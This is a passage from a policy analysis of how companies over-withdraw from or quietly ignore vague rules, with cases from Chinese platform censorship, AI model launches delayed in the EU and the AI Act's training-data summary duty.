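The competing explanation is haste and a shortage of expertise. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, soon to be China's paramount leader, told a party conference that the country had too few trained people to write all the laws it needed. Deng (1978) argued that the first versions would have to be imperfect, but that it was "better to have some laws than none". Much later, a veteran of the legislative process told the South China Morning Post that lawmakers had preferred "rough" laws to "delicate" ones in order to have them sooner. The veteran said this had caused problems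 in enforcement, and lawmakers now had to fix the existing laws.

Hasty drafting explains a vague definition better than it explains a vague limit on speech. Regulators can fix a definition once people complain, and they narrowed one in the rules on human-like AI within four months. But ByteDance's founder apologised in 2018 for violating "socialist core values", and the phrase was still in the generative AI measures five years later, so the authorities have had plenty of time to define it. They can also be specific, since many of the orders that reached Weibo named the accounts to close and the posts to delete. They probably value being able to decide later what the phrase covers.

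Why a rule is vague matters to a company deciding whether to wait. If officials wrote it in a hurry, the company can ask for guidance and reasonably hope to get it. If officials want the limit to stay uncertain, asking won't help, and the company has to infer the limit from what happens to other companies.

### What ByteDance added in April 2018

Neihan Duanzi had more than 17 million monthly users in mid-2017, according to Sixth Tone's *The Last Laugh*. The broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close it permanently, so the closure was not the company overreacting to a complaint about vulgarity, though it looks like that. The measures ByteDance added on its own initiative applied to other products.

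| Date in 2018 | What the regulator ordered | What ByteDance did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Stop new accounts from uploading video to Toutiao, and purge existing programmes | Stopped the uploads and threatened to ban existing users who posted illegal content |
| 9 April | Remove Toutiao from app stores for three weeks | Lost new downloads of its main app |
| 10 April | Close Neihan Duanzi and its public accounts for good, and clean up similar audiovisual products | Closed the app; temporarily blocked all comments and livestreams on Douyin, its short-video app, and announced an "anti-addiction" system there |
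| 11 April | No new order published | Closed five Toutiao channels and promised to raise its moderators from 6,000 to 10,000 |

ByteDance froze uploads by new Toutiao accounts because the regulator demanded it, according to China Media Project, which tracks Chinese media policy. Even this first row is easy to misread, because Caixin Global's *Online Media Giant Bans New Users From Uploading Clips* (2018) described the freeze as Toutiao's response to an order to remove harmful content.

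The instruction to clean up similar products is harder to classify because the regulator used a Chinese idiom that means inferring three things from one, so ByteDance had to decide what counted as similar. Blocking comments and livestreams on Douyin could fall within the instruction, since Douyin is a video product. Closing the five Toutiao channels is a better candidate for over-withdrawal. They carried jokes, quotes, funny pictures, beautiful pictures and pictures of beautiful women, and a channel of quotes is unlikely to count as an audiovisual programme. Sixth Tone reported that Toutiao closed them "proactively", but officials may still have asked for this in a phone call or meeting that the public record would not show.

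Hiring more moderators was over-compliance, because it removed nothing by itself, though it wasn't necessarily voluntary. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced it in an apology posted at about 4 a.m., the night after the closure order arrived. China Media Project, which translated the letter, likened it to the self-criticism that people in China have long made before political leaders. Zhang wrote that the company had never properly understood the guidance it had received over the years, but he was under so much pressure that the letter is poor evidence of what the company had actually misunderstood.

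ByteDance may not have known what the authorities objected to. Users pointed out that Weibo also had vulgar content, and some suspected that the authorities feared the ByteDance app's close-knit community, whose members recognised one another by secret codes. If they were right, deleting pictures of beautiful women did not address the real objection. A company that can't tell which feature caused offence may remove everything that might have, including features the regulator never minded.

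### ChatGPT-like apps in Apple's Chinese store

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its App Store in China. It is unclear how many of them the government had chosen for removal. TechNode reported that Apple's notice to developers attributed the removal to government orders. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* quotes Apple as telling developers only that the apps "include content that is illegal in China". According to Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store*, Apple told the developer of OpenCat, an app that used ChatGPT, that the decision was "based on our review" and cited a missing permit.

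Apple gave a much more specific explanation in April 2024, when it removed WhatsApp and Threads. It said the CAC had ordered it to remove both apps on national security grounds (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The difference suggests that in 2023 the authorities gave Apple only a general instruction or a new set of rules, and that Apple decided which apps to remove.

Most of the removals were probably not over-withdrawals. Rules on "deep synthesis", China's term for generating or altering content with AI, had applied since January 2023, and Apple told developers that they needed a licence from the industry ministry. OpenCat did not have one and, as an app built on ChatGPT, had little prospect of getting one, so Apple would have removed it under a clearer rule too.

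Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech recognition company iFlytek, is a better candidate for over-withdrawal. It disappeared with the other apps and returned about twelve hours later, after what iFlytek described as an update. The law had not changed in that time, so it allowed Spark on terms that iFlytek could meet quickly. However, the update may have fixed a real breach. Someone close to the regulators had told a Chinese newspaper that the apps fell short on data collection and would take "a long time" to return, though the prediction about timing was wrong for Spark.

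In this case, an intermediary removed other companies' products, as probably also happened with the American student newspapers after the GDPR. An intermediary like Apple risks its whole business in the country if it leaves an illegal app in its store, but loses very little if it removes a lawful one. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, stayed in the store throughout, but only people with invitation codes could use it.

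Limited access is also the closest a Chinese AI company can come to leaving the market. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), excludes companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company unsure what the measures require of a public service could therefore keep a model for its own research and postpone the public release.

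### Rules for AI companions

The CAC published draft measures on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies the following April. The measures took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. They mainly target AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships. Providers must control content, carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

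The CAC's draft measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services covered any product that imitates human personality and communication and interacts with people emotionally through text, images, sound or video (Chinese text in Huanqiu, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). Within days, two Han Kun lawyers noted that "emotional interaction" might need further definition (贾 and 龙, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 2026). They also read the draft as covering services offered to Chinese users from abroad. On a wide reading, a customer service chatbot that consoles an angry customer could have counted as a companion.

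The agencies limited the final measures to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, which probably excludes the customer service chatbot. A company that had stripped its chatbot of any warmth in January would have given up something the final measures allowed, in response to a draft it had no duty to obey.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures' narrower definition still needs improvement, and suggest a general description followed by a list of examples. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Without that distinction, a company that only supplies a model to a companion app may not know how much of the compliance work it is responsible for.

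A language tutor app might remember its pupils, joke with them and encourage them to come back each day, and its maker may be unsure whether this counts as ongoing emotional interaction. The company could carry out the safety assessment and build the anti-addiction tools, or it could delete the tutor's memory and personality, which would probably be cheaper. If the measures did not cover tutors, deleting these features would be over-withdrawal, but few users would recognise it because the tutor would still work. Comparing versions of such apps from before and after 15 July might reveal such cuts, although companies change their products for many other reasons.

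### Filters that block harmless posts

Platforms remove far more content through routine filtering than in response to published orders. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* explains that they generally use lists of keywords, and software acts on any post that contains one. Keyword matching can't distinguish praise from criticism. Around the Communist Party's congress in October 2017, the messaging app WeChat blocked neutral and possibly favourable references to government policies as well as hostile ones.

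The filtering can also extend beyond China. As of 2022, Microsoft's Bing omitted terms that the Chinese government considered sensitive from its search suggestions in the United States and Canada, according to ChinaFile. This did not affect users in China, and Microsoft may have found it easier to keep one list for everyone than two.

### Weibo's disobedience

The same industry also disobeys orders, and the former Weibo censor documented how. The censor gave CPJ several hundred pages of internal instructions from April 2011 to late 2014, when Weibo had about 150 censors. A government relations specialist at its parent company, Sina, received orders from various agencies and passed them on. The censor described most of these as clear, direct and urgent. The specialist also attended government meetings on broad censorship guidelines and came back with "some very vague orders".

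In January 2013, journalists at *Southern Weekly* protested that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party, and blamed the propaganda chief of Guangdong province. Weibo's managers told the censors to remove posts that attacked the official or called for his resignation, but to leave up ordinary mentions and negative posts. The next day they told the censors not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a rival microblog, and three days later they added "Do not overkill" to the instructions.

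The managers could choose among several degrees of censorship. Censors could stop people from sharing a post, or hide it from everyone except its author, who would not know. Managers did not order the second when the first was enough to stop the news from spreading. They were stricter on the most dangerous subjects. After an armed attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, they told the censors to act resolutely against posts blaming the police or ethnic policy, and warned them that the police were watching. The managers knew that a serious mistake could get their site closed. The authorities had closed Fanfou, an earlier microblogging site, for 16 months after its users posted about riots in the same region.

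Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, classified leaked Weibo documents and found that Weibo disobeyed 16 per cent of the government's directives, mainly because it worried that censoring more strictly than Tencent could drive users there. Miller also found that the division of power among many Chinese agencies added to the disobedience. To see what the censors did, Miller recovered censored posts from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo messages.

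The 16 per cent figure comes from one company more than a decade ago. It counts directives rather than posts, so the share of posts that escaped censorship could be much higher or lower. It is still good evidence that a platform that can't leave and that the state can close will sometimes disobey the state to keep its customers.

Vagueness probably explains little of Weibo's non-compliance, because its managers often understood exactly what officials wanted. Their motive was similar to that of the European websites that kept tracking visitors who had refused, since complying would have meant losing business. But copying Tencent was also a sensible response to an unclear limit. If regulators go after the worst offender first, a platform that is no laxer than its main rival is fairly safe.

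### Repeat offenders and campaigns

Regulators have punished Toutiao many times. When the CAC's Beijing office suspended its channels in December 2017, it also said the app had no licence to run an online news service. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator accused Toutiao and Kuaishou, a rival video app, of broadcasting online without permits. Whether a company holds a licence is clear-cut, and officials can hardly have overlooked Toutiao, which had more than 120 million users by then. It seems to have grown very large while breaking clear rules that nobody enforced.

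Toutiao was sanctioned again in autumn 2018, about half a year after Zhang had promised 4,000 more moderators. Beijing's culture inspectors found 16 pornographic articles in one of its channels and imposed what they called the maximum administrative penalty, TechNode (2018) reported. Sixteen articles are very few for an app of that size, and no number of moderators would catch every one. Counts of repeat offenders therefore do not distinguish companies that ignore the rules from those that try hard to meet a standard nobody could meet perfectly.

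The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as a cycle of lax and harsh enforcement. In her account, leaders hear about problems late because lower officials are reluctant to report bad news. Once the leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to appear strict, until the leaders relax enforcement because of the damage to business.

If she is right, the same company can ignore a rule and over-withdraw under it within a few months, even if its wording stays the same. In lax periods, the company saves money by ignoring a costly duty. During a campaign, the expected penalty rises suddenly and the company has little idea how high it will go, so it deletes whatever might attract attention. ByteDance followed much the same pattern, growing without licences and then closing channels overnight. A study of over-withdrawal in China would have to check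 whether deleted features came back after the campaign, since many cuts could be temporary.

A campaign also weakens the protection that Weibo found in matching its rival, because the regulator can penalise several platforms for the same kind of problem. In September 2025 the CAC penalised Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, on the 11th, Weibo and Kuaishou on the 20th, and Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser on the 23rd. All five cases concerned content in lists of trending topics, and the CAC accused Toutiao and UC Browser of "damaging the online ecosystem", according to Caixin Global's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025).

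Labelling rules have met more ordinary resistance. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content, and the CAC has run a separate drive to make accounts label fictional short videos. In that drive, it closed accounts for posting invented stories without labels, including one that used images of disabled people to win sympathy and sell goods, according to a notice reposted by the trading platform Webull. The labelling duty is easy to understand and takes seconds to meet, but the accounts had a commercial reason to ignore it, because fewer people will send money to a character they know is fictional.

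## AI models and features withheld from the European Union

Chinese platforms cannot easily leave their home market, but an American AI company can decide separately for each product whether and when to launch in Europe. Only a few companies make these decisions, and most launches have a known date, so researchers can count delays more easily than the newspaper blocks of 2018.

### How often models arrive late

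The largest count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
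| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU's 71-day wait was for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could use the model through its programming interface (API) from the same day as American developers.

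GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. It seems to have counted a model twice if it reached both places late, since 11 per cent of 375 (about 41) and 7 per cent (about 26) add up to almost 68. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and most of those to data protection law. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. They presumably could not settle on a main cause for the remaining three.

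### How reliable the causes are

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Companies supply much of the public information about their launches, and they have an incentive to blame regulation. A company that was short of chips and worried about the GDPR would probably mention only the GDPR. When a company gave no reason, the researchers inferred one from circumstances such as the type of product.

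The researchers call their attributions tentative and say regulation was not necessarily the only cause in those 56 cases. One of them, John Lidiard, was less cautious when quoted in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026). He said European regulation, primarily the GDPR, had "led" companies to delay or withhold models.

Regulation would explain only half of the 56 cases if the researchers were wrong about 22 of them. That many mistakes are possible because the cases are not independent. When a company decides to keep a whole type of model out of Europe, every later model of that type adds another case, so a mistake about the reason for that decision affects all of them.

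The dataset also leaves out AI features inside other products, some of which took longer to arrive. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived nine months late and in only eight member states. Differences in language or between national regulators might explain why the other 19 did not yet have AI Overviews. The text of EU law cannot by itself explain it, because the GDPR applies in all 27.

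### Meta's multimodal models

Meta delayed or withheld a larger share of its releases than the other three companies. According to the think tank CEPA, in May 2024 it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in an objection form. Meta paused the plan when Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected.

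Meta announced on 18 July 2024 that it would keep its next Llama models out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable (SpaceWar, 2024). Llama is Meta's family of downloadable models, and the new ones were multimodal, meaning they could handle images, video or audio as well as text. Meta continued to release text-only models in Europe. This matches GovAI's finding that images, audio and live video seem to face greater barriers than text, perhaps because people are easy to identify by face or voice.

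Meta's licences for the multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models grant no rights to individuals who live in the EU or companies based there, but they let Europeans use products that others have built on the models. A start-up in Berlin therefore cannot build a photo app on Llama 4, but people in Berlin can use an American app built on it. The exclusion does little to protect Europeans' photographs, so Meta was probably more concerned about its own legal position as the supplier of the model.

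Meta had some grounds for calling the law unpredictable. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and in 2024 it was unclear whether a company could train on public posts by claiming a "legitimate interest" or needed each person's consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that legitimate interest could be enough, depending on the circumstances. Meta still excluded the EU when it released Llama 4 four months later. The Board's answer may have been too conditional to be useful, or Meta may have had other reasons.

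Meta also had little to lose, since it earns nothing directly when a European developer downloads Llama for free, while a GDPR fine would be based on its worldwide turnover. The economic models predict that a firm will leave under these conditions. A large company can weigh them for each product, which may be why Meta, with hundreds of millions of European users, treated Llama much as Lee Enterprises treated its local newspapers.

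### The United Kingdom as a comparison

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so companies face nearly the same data protection rules in both places. GovAI thinks companies delayed fewer models in the UK because the EU enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models. Meta's licences fit this pattern, excluding the EU but not the UK.

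The gap of four percentage points amounts to about 15 releases. GovAI attributes it to both aggressive enforcement, which raises the expected penalty, and slow clarification, which leaves the rule vaguer. Either can lead a firm to withhold a release, and the EU had more of both under the same law, so the comparison cannot show whether earlier guidance alone would have closed the gap.

Language may also contribute. The EU has 24 official languages, and a company might hold back a product that works badly in most of them, whereas English is enough for the UK. But the EU is the larger market, which gives companies more reason to launch there. The EU's slower guidance also cannot explain why 7 per cent of releases reached the UK late or never.

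### Why delays became rarer

Delays have generally become less common, according to GovAI, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This could be due to chance. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or about 20 in five months. If each had an independent 11 per cent chance of reaching the EU late, all 20 would arrive on time about one time in ten. Companies probably released more models per month in 2026 than average, so chance is a less likely explanation than this figure suggests.

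GovAI offers two explanations for the longer decline. One is that the companies changed from research organisations into businesses, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere. The other is that regulators gradually clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The economic models predict that either change would reduce withdrawals, because the first makes the market more valuable and the second makes the rule less vague.

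Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at when the decline began. If the companies' own development was the cause, delays should have fallen in the EU and the UK at about the same time. If regulatory guidance mattered more, delays should have fallen first in the UK, where the guidance came earlier.

### Whether the AI Act keeps models out

Some companies and commentators blamed the AI Act for delays well before it could have caused many. In November 2024, when none of the Act's duties applied yet, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reviewed several postponed launches and noted that the law cited was the DMA for Apple, the GDPR for Meta and the AI Act for OpenAI. When TechRepublic blamed "EU AI rules" the following April, little of the Act applied beyond its first bans.

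GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its data could hardly have shown such an effect. The duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months covered, and the Commission could not enforce them during that time. A provider unsure what the Act required could therefore stay in Europe at almost no risk. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

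Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine providers, evaluate their models and restrict the models' access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it asked some providers how they prevent model theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use (Unless, *Model access is a supply chain*, 2026).

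None of the best-known launches since then is a clear case of a company withholding a model because of the Act. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September without an option to keep customer data in Europe. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) concluded that the model "didn't reach Europe at all", which overstates the problem. The missing option shut out only customers that must keep their data in the EU, and most paying subscribers elsewhere were waiting too, because OpenAI had given business and security partners access first.

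The EU also waited three months for Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The article appeared on 10 September, so the wait overlapped with the aftermath of a US order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models. In the same month, OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

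The Act could also influence whether Meta publishes the weights of Muse Wonder, the model it released in October. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and Meta had not said whether it would publish them (Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Genuinely free and open models are exempt from some of the documentation that providers owe the AI Office, which gives Meta a reason to publish the weights under an open licence. A licence that excluded Europeans, as Llama 4's does, would be very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

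All these launches came within about ten weeks of the start of enforcement, which is a short time to look for withdrawals. A company that holds back a model because of the Act also does not have to announce it. The Commission has not yet shown how strictly it will enforce the duties, so companies may still be waiting to find out.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple, which is not one of GovAI's four companies, has withheld features of its phones and tablets. It blames the DMA, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

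Apple withheld Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from the EU in 2024. It released the features there in the spring of 2025, although the text of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) had not changed. This suggests over-withdrawal, but the first version worked only in English, so Apple may have needed some of that time to add European languages.

In June 2026 Apple said that Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, though Europeans would still get it on Macs, Apple Watches and the Vision Pro headset (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). This is unusually good evidence that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) influenced the decision, because the company, assistant and territory are the same for all these devices, but the Commission has applied the DMA's platform duties to the operating systems of the iPhone and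 iPad and not to those of the others.

Apple and the Commission describe the dispute differently, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). Apple said that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It said it had designed a solution and a plan to introduce it over 18 months, but that the Commission had rejected its proposals. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied other assistants an equal chance with iPhone users. He said that "absolutely nothing" in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products.

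These accounts are compatible, because a gradual rollout and a temporary exemption could be the same proposal. If Apple opened its system to rivals gradually over 18 months, Siri AI would have an advantage during that time. Regnier is right that the DMA does not forbid Siri AI, but Apple objects to the terms for launching it.

The clear-rule test suggests that ambiguity did not keep Siri AI out of Europe. Apple had negotiated for several months and knew that the Commission wanted access to be equal from the start. Regnier compared the DMA to a speed limit, the standard example of a clear rule. Apple could argue that the Commission misreads the law, but only the EU's courts could settle that, probably only after Apple launched the assistant on its own terms and faced a penalty. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen,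 on 30 June. Siri AI was still blocked on European iPhones the next day (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

### Withholding as bargaining

A company might also withhold a product to put pressure on legislators. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay of Siri AI less remarkable than the way Apple announced it. Apple published an unusually sharp press release blaming the EU, which critics saw as a deliberate strategy to build pressure. Apple says it spent months proposing solutions, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, said the company was "deeply disappointed".

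The economic models leave out this motive because their firms take the law as given. Suppose the hypothetical testing company faces a clear rule, spends 20 on testing in a market worth 41, and so earns 21 a year. If it could persuade legislators to require only 10 units of testing, its profit would rise by 10 a year for the next ten years, or 100 in total. By leaving for one year, it would give up 21 in profit. It should leave if doing so raises the chance of the looser law by more than 21 percentage points, even though it knows exactly what the current law requires and could comply at a profit.

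Small companies have little reason to withhold products as a bargaining tactic, because legislators would hardly notice their absence. If bargaining is common, the companies that withhold products should include some of the largest, and they should publicize the decision. Apple and Meta both fit this pattern. But large companies also face the largest fines, and each withheld feature would earn only a small part of their European revenue, so ordinary caution would lead to much the same behaviour.

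Apple's decision to launch Siri AI on its other devices counts against the simplest version of the bargaining theory, since withholding it from every device would have put more pressure on Brussels. Apple may still have withheld it from the iPhone to gain leverage, because that is the device on which most Europeans would miss the assistant.

The return test could help to tell confusion from bargaining, because clarifying the rules without loosening them should satisfy a company that was confused but not one that was bargaining. When GovAI's study appeared, the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that would make data protection rules easier for AI developers to work with. If it passes and Meta then drops the EU exclusion from its licences, either explanation will still fit, because the proposal could both clarify and loosen the law.

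BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, and the privacy group noyb reject the idea that the law is to blame for the missing products. They argue that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy, TechRepublic reported. They are right about products that break a clear rule, since the law is meant to keep those off the market. Their argument is weaker for a product such as Llama 4, whose lawfulness in Europe nobody has tested in court.

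### AI projects that companies abandon

Legal worries may stop some AI projects long before they reach any market. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses a public database of AI incidents to study why organisations abandoned 91 AI systems between 2016 and 2025. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 38 of these decisions (37 in the paper's summary table), and the laws involved often concerned data protection, or discrimination in fields such as housing and hiring. A case could have several causes, and ethical concerns contributed to 81.

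These figures probably exaggerate how much the law affects AI projects in general. A system usually enters an incident database because it has caused trouble, and 85 per cent of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. By then a company may be facing an investigation or lawsuit, which is a different problem from not knowing what the law requires.

Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Legal concerns were a reason in only one of the 17 cases, a tool to help software engineers manage infrastructure, and the respondent who described it also selected all five other categories of reason. Technical problems during development were a reason in 14 cases, and a lack of money, computing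 power or expertise in nine.

The survey is too small to measure how often law stops a project. It probably understates the effect on consumer products, because many of the projects were internal tools, such as software to summarise engineers' notifications or predict bugs. These tools raise few legal questions, so a company that is unsure about the GDPR has much less to fear from them than from a chatbot with millions of users.

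Chappidi and Singh list "regulatory flight", a decision not to develop a technology in places with stricter rules, and a lack of regulatory guidance among the possible reasons for abandoning a project. But their count of incidents omits systems that an organisation stopped in one place and kept running elsewhere, such as Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, and continued to operate in Pittsburgh. The count would therefore also omit a model that a company offers everywhere except the EU.

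## AI rules that companies have quietly left unmet

The EU's AI Act requires companies that release a general-purpose AI model there to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Most of the other documentation the Act requires from these companies goes only to regulators or business customers. Because the summaries are public, outsiders can check whether a company has published one and how much it discloses.

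### What a company has to disclose

The AI Act requires the summary of training content to be "sufficiently detailed", and its preamble adds that it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The AI Office made this more specific on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, by issuing a six-page form with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

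The company first identifies itself and the model and gives the rough amount and type of training data. It then lists its sources, including public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, users' data and synthetic data. For scraped material, it has to name its crawlers, describe their behaviour, give the collection period and summarise the top 10 per cent of domains by volume of content, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. The domain requirement is somewhat lighter for smaller companies. Finally, the company explains how it respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

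MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the form's domain list. The think tank Open Future had proposed a stricter form, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it complained that the AI Office had settled for broad ranges instead of exact figures. Still, a company that filled in every box would know it had done most of what the AI Office wanted.

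Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary from the day of release, while companies have until August 2027 to write summaries for older ones.

### Counting the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has searched for the summaries since the first winter. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method and first results for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Later counts come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list on its website.

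| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Chinese companies with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | About 20 | 1 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 4 |

In January, almost six months after the form became available, the researchers found five summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Four came from small or open projects, and the fifth was a Microsoft document that resembled the form but had a different title. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Google's published description of the data behind Gemini 3 Pro included any data the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", as quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

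By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine them, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had published summaries of their training data. The duty to do so had not changed since January, so approaching enforcement explains the timing better than new clarity does. Companies may also have needed the year to trace their data, but small projects such as the Swiss model Apertus had finished their summaries months earlier, and Apertus got the best marks of the first five.

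Some companies then did more than they had to. The December list includes summaries for Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, released in 2023, which did not need them until August 2027. Once a company has worked out how to fill in the form, writing another summary probably takes little work.

### How the grades work

The researchers split the form into 242 questions, such as whether the company gave a contact address. Each answer scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions count for more. They average the scores into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether a reader can find and understand it). One researcher scores each summary and a second checks the scores.

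In August the average grade was a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. By December, 46 of the 64 graded summaries had some form of C for transparency, 15 had an A or a B, and three had a D. Nvidia was the only large American company with a B. Most of the others at that level were small European or open projects.

A grade of C does not prove that a company broke the rules. The researchers score optional boxes on the form as if they were mandatory, so a company that fills in only what is required loses points. Grades also depend on how a company gets its data. Bria, which makes image generators, trains only on licensed material and so has little to disclose. A company that scraped millions of websites has a harder form to complete and more reason to be vague.

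### Empty answers

Companies have not fully answered several clear questions on the form. According to the lab's August audit, no company had said which websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers. A newspaper needs a crawler's name to block it. Most companies said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its many dated versions, so a writer cannot check whether a page was in the training data.

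Other answers give little information. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about training data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This is paper compliance, since the document exists but a copyright holder can't act on it.

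Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep their training-data summaries vague, and clearer rules would not remove it. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries list no scraped domains. The Dublin lab that graded the summaries found that none of them mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in AI training lawsuits. Naming a website could give its owner evidence for a lawsuit, which may worry a company much more than a low grade.

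Raskolnikov's account of legal advice would predict a gradual loosening, but there is little sign of one so far. The grades for OpenAI's summaries are the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, and those for Anthropic's have barely changed. But these grades are coarse and cover only a few months, and the regulator has not been silent since August.

### Missing summaries and disputed ones

Some missing summaries are probably breaches of the simplest kind. IBM, Writer, ServiceNow and the Italian company Almawave account for ten of the 46 models on the December list, and the lab has found no summary from any of these four companies. The other 36 models come from companies that have published at least one summary and so know about the duty. Anthropic has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but the lab found none for six earlier ones released after the duty began, including Opus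 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. This is roughly what one would expect if the company started publishing when fines became possible and did not add summaries for earlier models.

In other cases, no authority has settled whether a model needs its own summary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab tracking these summaries acknowledges that if OpenAI built Sol from Luna, it might not owe a separate one unless the two differ significantly. The lab still plans to treat such models as separate, because both are powerful enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Google published one document for a whole family of Gemini models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote a summary for each model. The lab prefers a summary for each model because separate summaries often reveal important differences within a family. It lists 14 Google models as missing summaries, though Google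 might say that an existing document covers some of them.

The lab's count could also be too low. The August audit named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi among the Chinese companies releasing models, but in December they appear in neither the group with summaries nor the group without. Some of their models may not legally count as being on the EU market, which is hard to judge when anyone can download the weights.

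The public cannot tell whether a company ignored the duty or has a legal argument for its silence, because the company doesn't have to explain. A line on its website such as "see the summary for Luna" would be enough to show the difference.

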